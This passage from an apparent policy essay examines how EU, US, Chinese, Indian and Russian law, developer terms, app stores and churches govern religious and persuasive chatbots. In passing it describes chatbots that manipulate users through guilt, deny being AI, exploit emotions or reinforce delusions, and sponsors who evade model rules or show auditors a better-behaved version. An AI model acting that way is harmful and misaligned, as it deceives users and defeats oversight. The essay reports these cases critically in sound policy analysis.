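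A shift in belief may not be enough either. The Commission says that distortion can affect how people form beliefs, but the ban's wording, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the technique to cause someone to take a decision. Being baptised or giving money is clearly a decision, but moving from 40 to 50 out of 100 on whether God exists probably isn't.

The ban can apply even if the sponsor intends no harm. It can cover a system that learned manipulative tactics in training, such as making users feel guilty to keep them talking, unless the tactics were incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions. Ordinary fabrication, such as misquoting John's Gospel, is unlikely to break the ban if the provider has warned users about errors and tried to prevent them.

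Daniel's first chatbot, which told him who ran it and what the church hoped for, should be lawful. The Commission says persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but must be open about the system's aims, give accurate information and leave people free to judge. Parts of this account are hard to apply to religion. No regulator can check whether a description of hell is accurate. The Commission also says that persuasion benefits both sides, and a regulator who took this literally would have to decide whether becoming a Christian was good for Daniel.

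The second ban covers people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority must show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the chatbot impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. Loneliness doesn't qualify, because anyone can be lonely, and the same presumably applies to grief. Exploiting either could still break the first ban. Migrants can qualify, and one of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that uses their discontent to push them towards extremist views, including violence. The Commission also warns that systems designed to keep children dependent can shape their values and beliefs, and says that a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children.

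The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of a law's preamble, lists religious minorities among the groups that may be easier to exploit. This could protect Muslim refugees from a chatbot that offers help with asylum papers in return for baptism. But it could also encourage officials to assume that Muslims in Europe cannot judge a missionary's arguments for themselves, which would be condescending and would limit their freedom to hear those arguments.

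The main objection to these bans is that they may deter honest sponsors more than dishonest ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold for the bans as high, with some highly subjective elements. A careful diocese might drop a legitimate chatbot, while an anonymous operator would ignore the law. The Commission's guidelines advise authorities to read the bans narrowly, which should reassure the diocese, but the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur points out in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding.

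Enforcement has barely started. A Portuguese government summary, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, says the Commission had no reported breaches to consider in its first review of the bans. Member states were supposed to name their enforcement authorities by August 2025, but in March 2026 the official list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). These authorities would handle a church's chatbot built on someone else's model, while the EU's AI Office handles chatbots made by the model's own developer, such as ChatGPT. The Office's unit for evaluating advanced models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Act also covers providers based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, 2026, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*), but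 collecting a fine from a ministry with no staff or money in Europe would be difficult.

The EU is paying more attention to general-purpose assistants and to children. In August 2026 it made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot on its list of digital services that face tougher rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). Because ChatGPT receives far more religious questions than any religious app, supervising it more closely could affect more believers than a case against a church.

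The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would require providers of AI companions open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The rule could cover an AI Jesus that remembers a child's troubles, and a regulator could apply it without taking a position on Christian beliefs. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may appear only over time.

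### What American law can reach

In the United States, the First Amendment protects speech and the free exercise of religion from government interference. Courts usually uphold a law that singles out speech for its subject or message only if the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, and few laws pass this test. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court applied it and struck down an Arizona town's rules that allowed political signs to be larger and stay up longer than a small church's signs giving directions to its services. A law against chatbots that seek converts, or one against chatbots that promote socialism, would face the same test.

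Courts also refuse to decide whether a religious belief is true. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), prosecutors accused leaders of the "I AM" movement of fraud, partly for claiming that they could heal the sick. The trial judge let the jury consider only whether the defendants sincerely believed their claims, and the Supreme Court held that a jury could not consider whether the claims were true. By the same reasoning, a jury could not decide whether Jesus speaks through an app, but it could decide whether the app's makers had lied about who reads users' messages.

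It is less settled whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. A church would have a stronger claim than Character.AI because it writes its chatbot's instructions to spread its own message.

Laws on fraud, data security and child safety can still bind the religious and political sponsors of belief-promoting chatbots, as long as the laws don't single those chatbots out. Under *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), a neutral law that applies to everyone is usually valid even if it burdens someone's religion, although a 1993 statute gives believers more protection against federal rules.

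Federal consumer law has a large gap, however. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices, but its authority is mostly limited to for-profit organisations. It could pursue a company that lied about an AI Jesus, but probably not a genuine church that told the same lie. The federal law requiring parental consent before online services collect data from children under 13 has a similar gap. State officials can often do more, since many states also police fraud by charities.

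General law has already put pressure on the makers of companion chatbots. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a €5 million European privacy fine and a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission within 14 months. California's companion chatbot law lets people sue without waiting for a regulator. A grieving family could use such laws against the maker of a religious companion without asking a court to judge the chatbot's theology.

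Officials can also use consumer protection law as a pretext for controlling speech. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened four AI companies with a deceptive-practices claim because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, the law professor Genevieve Lakier says that Bailey cannot use such threats to change how companies' products talk about Trump. She relies on *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ruled that officials may not pressure private companies to punish speech the government dislikes. Another law professor, Evelyn Douek, warns that such a threat may work anyway if companies would rather appease a politician than fight him. This is a serious objection to giving officials broad powers over "deceptive" chatbots,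 because an atheist attorney general could threaten a church over its chatbot in the same way.

The government has more freedom when it is the customer. President Trump's 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" limits federal purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings objects that neutrality is unattainable, and that the order defines ideological bias broadly enough to include concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. The order does not ban any private chatbot. It also makes an exception for ideological judgements that the user asks for or can readily see, so a federal agency could perhaps buy an openly Catholic tool for military chaplains. But developers that want government contracts may also adjust the models they sell to everyone else.

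### When governments control belief

Chinese law shows how strictly a government can control religious content online. Rules that took effect in March 2022 require a licence to provide religious information online, including through apps and messaging services. Foreign organisations cannot get one. Licensed religious bodies may preach only on their own platforms, through approved clergy, to people who have registered under their real names. The rules also forbid anyone to stream ceremonies such as Mass and baptism or to induce minors to believe in a religion.

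A chatbot that explained the Trinity to the Chinese public would almost certainly need this licence. It would also come under the 2023 rules on generative AI, which require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. An unregistered house church could not realistically comply. The state also promotes its own beliefs through the same technology. *At the 23rd Collective Study Session*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that Xi Jinping told senior officials in November 2025 to keep the internet under Party leadership and praised the strengthening of "mainstream values" there. CSET's introduction suggests that Xi sees AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control.

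Other countries regulate conversion itself. About a dozen Indian states have laws against converting people by force, fraud or "allurement". Supporters say poor people need protection from missions that trade schooling or medicine for baptism. That concern is legitimate, and even the European Court in *Kokkinakis* thought offering material advantages could be improper. But the 2021 law in Uttar Pradesh counts a threat of "divine displeasure" as allurement, so a chatbot that answered a question about hell could put its sponsor at legal risk. Anyone who wants to convert must notify officials 60 days in advance. Returning to one's immediately previous religion does not count as conversion, which in a mostly Hindu state helps those who want recent converts back. The law might therefore punish the sponsor of a Christian chatbot for converting a Hindu man, but not the sponsor of a Hindu chatbot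 that used the same methods to bring him back.

Russia's 2016 restrictions on missionary work also cover the internet. They largely limit such work to people authorised by a recognised religious group, a condition the Orthodox Church can meet much more easily than a new Protestant congregation can. A year later Russia banned the Jehovah's Witnesses as extremists.

These laws use many of the same terms as rules meant to protect users, such as fraud, pressure and the protection of minors. They are dangerous because officials can decide which messages count as harmful or withhold permission from groups they dislike. A European or American rule on "manipulative" religious AI would need independent courts and a narrow definition of harm to avoid the same result, but a later government could weaken both.

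### What model companies and app stores allow

A sponsor that uses another company's model must accept that company's terms, which tend to restrict politics more than religion. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned political campaigning but not religious persuasion. A church could therefore build a chatbot to win converts, provided it followed the policies' general bans on deceiving people and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Anthropic relaxed its political rules that year but still banned targeting voters and anything deceptive or disruptive to elections.

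Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should respond to a sponsor's instructions. Claude's constitution, published by Anthropic in January 2026, lets a business give the model a different name and personality or confine it to certain subjects, so a Catholic publisher could have it speak as a fictional theologian. But Anthropic does not want the model to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks, create false urgency or exploit a user's emotions against her interests. It should also give basic safety information if someone's life is in danger. Under those rules, Claude should refuse to play the second of Daniel's chatbots. The constitution describes intended behaviour, and a determined sponsor may still find instructions that get round it.

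Developers can enforce their terms quickly because a rented model runs on their computers. OpenAI cut off the bot that imitated Dean Phillips and, according to its makers, cut off the conservative chatbot GIPPR within weeks of its launch. Regulators are slower, but they normally have to give reasons and allow an appeal. The European Commission expects developers to forbid unlawful manipulation in their terms and to act when they learn of misuse, but not to monitor all their customers. A sponsor that runs its own open model is not bound by these terms. The AI Act's prohibitions still apply to it, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

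App stores can block a product before users see it. Apple's rules forbid "inaccurate or misleading quotations of religious texts", so an iPhone app whose AI Jesus cited a nonexistent chapter of Matthew would seem to break them. But a reviewer who tries an app for an hour cannot foresee what it will say to a million people. A sponsor can also put its chatbot on a website, where no app store reviews it.

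Relying on these companies lets a few firms, mostly American, decide what religious and political groups may build. Governments can also put pressure on these firms. In 2021 Apple removed the app Quran Majeed, which had millions of users worldwide, from its Chinese store because Chinese officials said it needed additional permits. Muslims in China lost access to the app without any court hearing the case, and Apple would have risked losing the Chinese market if it had refused.

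### What religious bodies can decide

Religious bodies can make rules about doctrine that a secular government should avoid, but they have mostly not done so. Adam Fenton and Chris Shannahan, who interviewed 28 religious leaders in Britain, write in Asia Times that they found only two official interventions on AI by religious institutions. One is a worldwide ban on generative AI that depicts the Sikh gurus and scriptures, issued by the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee, which governs many Sikh temples. The makers of the chatbot KhalsaGPT say they fully respect the committee, but they say they stopped work because of the risk of wrong answers, so their withdrawal is weak evidence that the ban had any effect.

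The other is the Rome Call, which the Vatican launched in 2020 with companies including Microsoft and IBM to develop shared ethics for the design of algorithms. It gives religious leaders a way to talk to the people who build the models. But signing is voluntary, and the Vatican cannot fine a company that breaks its promise.

Simon Cross, who advises the Church of England on AI, prefers principles to detailed rules. He told Fenton and Shannahan that a rule imposed from above would not suit such a varied church, because "the right solution is always contextual". A cathedral with paid staff and a village parish with one overworked vicar will need different things from a chatbot. But congregations are asking for more specific advice. The vicar cannot work out from a principle such as respect for human dignity whether the parish chatbot may ask for a phone number. A church could combine a few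 firm prohibitions, such as a ban on chatbots claiming to be priests, with principles for everything else.

A Quaker who works on British government chatbots described one such principle to the researchers. His unit counts a chatbot as successful if people spend little time with it. A church that adopted this measure would judge its chatbot by how soon users got an answer or found a person to talk to.

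In his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV argues that no AI is neutral, because it reflects the people who build, pay for, regulate and use it. He calls for "disarming" the technology so that it does not dominate humanity. His argument applies to Catholic chatbots as much as to commercial ones, so a bishop who approves the library a chatbot draws on also has to ask who pays for the software. However, an encyclical guides Catholics' moral judgement and does not provide a technical standard for testing apps.

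RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) recommends that religious leaders help shape how AI tools handle faith. They could best do this by checking doctrine, as the reviewers of a trial would. But most religious chatbots are made by people who never sought official approval, and a Baptist developer has little reason to heed a condemnation from the Vatican. Official oversight could also be used against dissenters. Catholics who want women priests might build a chatbot to argue their case, and bishops would be entitled to say that it misrepresents church teaching. If bishops could also have it shut down, they would be using a rule about accuracy to win a dispute within their own church.

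### Four measures that apply to every creed

A content-neutral measure treats a mosque, an atheist society and a socialist party alike, so officials can enforce it without judging anyone's beliefs. Four such measures differ considerably in cost and in how easily a hostile government could abuse them. The ratings in the last column are judgements, not measurements.

| Measure | Main benefit | Main cost | Risk to religious freedom |
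|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on minors' data | Sponsors cannot build up profiles of children's beliefs | Age checks, and less personal help for teenagers | Low, unless everyone must prove their identity |
| Audit access | Outsiders can test whether a sponsor's notice is true | Auditors' time and the sponsor's cooperation | Moderate, if auditors judge doctrine or read private messages |
| Handover to a person | Someone in danger can reach a human | Trained staff at all hours | Low to moderate, depending on who answers |
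| Sponsor registration | Investigators can find out who is responsible | Paperwork, which is hardest on small groups | High, because officials get a list and may refuse to register some groups |

Limits on minors' data offer the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. A law could forbid all chatbot operators to keep children's messages longer than necessary or use them for recruitment, whatever the messages are about. However, it is hard to find out which users are children. Italy's fine against the companion app Replika shows that regulators take age checks seriously, but asking every user for a passport would drive away adults with good reasons to be anonymous. A sponsor could avoid much of the problem by keeping as little data as possible about anyone. Parents should still be able to consent to a Sunday-school app that remembers which stories a child has read.

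Auditors would need access to the finished chatbot, not just the developer's model. They would pose as users, ask whether the chatbot is an AI, try to leave, and compare its behavior with its instructions and its public notice. Test accounts would give them most of what they need without exposing real confessions. They could inspect the church's systems to confirm that it deletes messages. Fenton and Shannahan also want developers to test applications for safety before release and governments to protect whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may be the only people able to report that a sponsor showed auditors a better-behaved version of the chatbot. A law could spare small groups by requiring audits only above, say, 100,000 monthly users, but the threshold would have to be the same for every creed.

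Handing a conversation to a human matters most when a user is losing touch with reality. RAND describes an analysis of 43 cases of "AI psychosis", in which conversations had reinforced delusions, including some users' belief that they were in contact with a higher power. Sponsors of religious chatbots therefore have particular reason to detect such delusions and bring in a human. If a ministry has 20,000 conversations a week, flags 1 per cent of them and spends half an hour on each, it needs 100 hours of staff time a week, or nearly three full-time workers. A small atheist group could instead refer users to an independent crisis line. All sponsors should offer that option, because their own staff may treat a frightened user as a potential recruit.

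Registration has the worst history of the four, though it sounds the mildest. In *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's rule that people needed a permit before going door to door to promote a cause. The Jehovah's Witnesses who brought the case said their authority to preach came from God, not the village. The Court also noted that a permit takes away a speaker's anonymity. If a public register of missionary chatbots listed the people behind Kairos, the Iranian police could use it to identify them. Governments could get much of the benefit of a register by requiring sponsors to name themselves to their own users and give an address for complaints, with an exception where this would put someone in danger. An investigator with a court order could then ask the hosting company who pays for the service.
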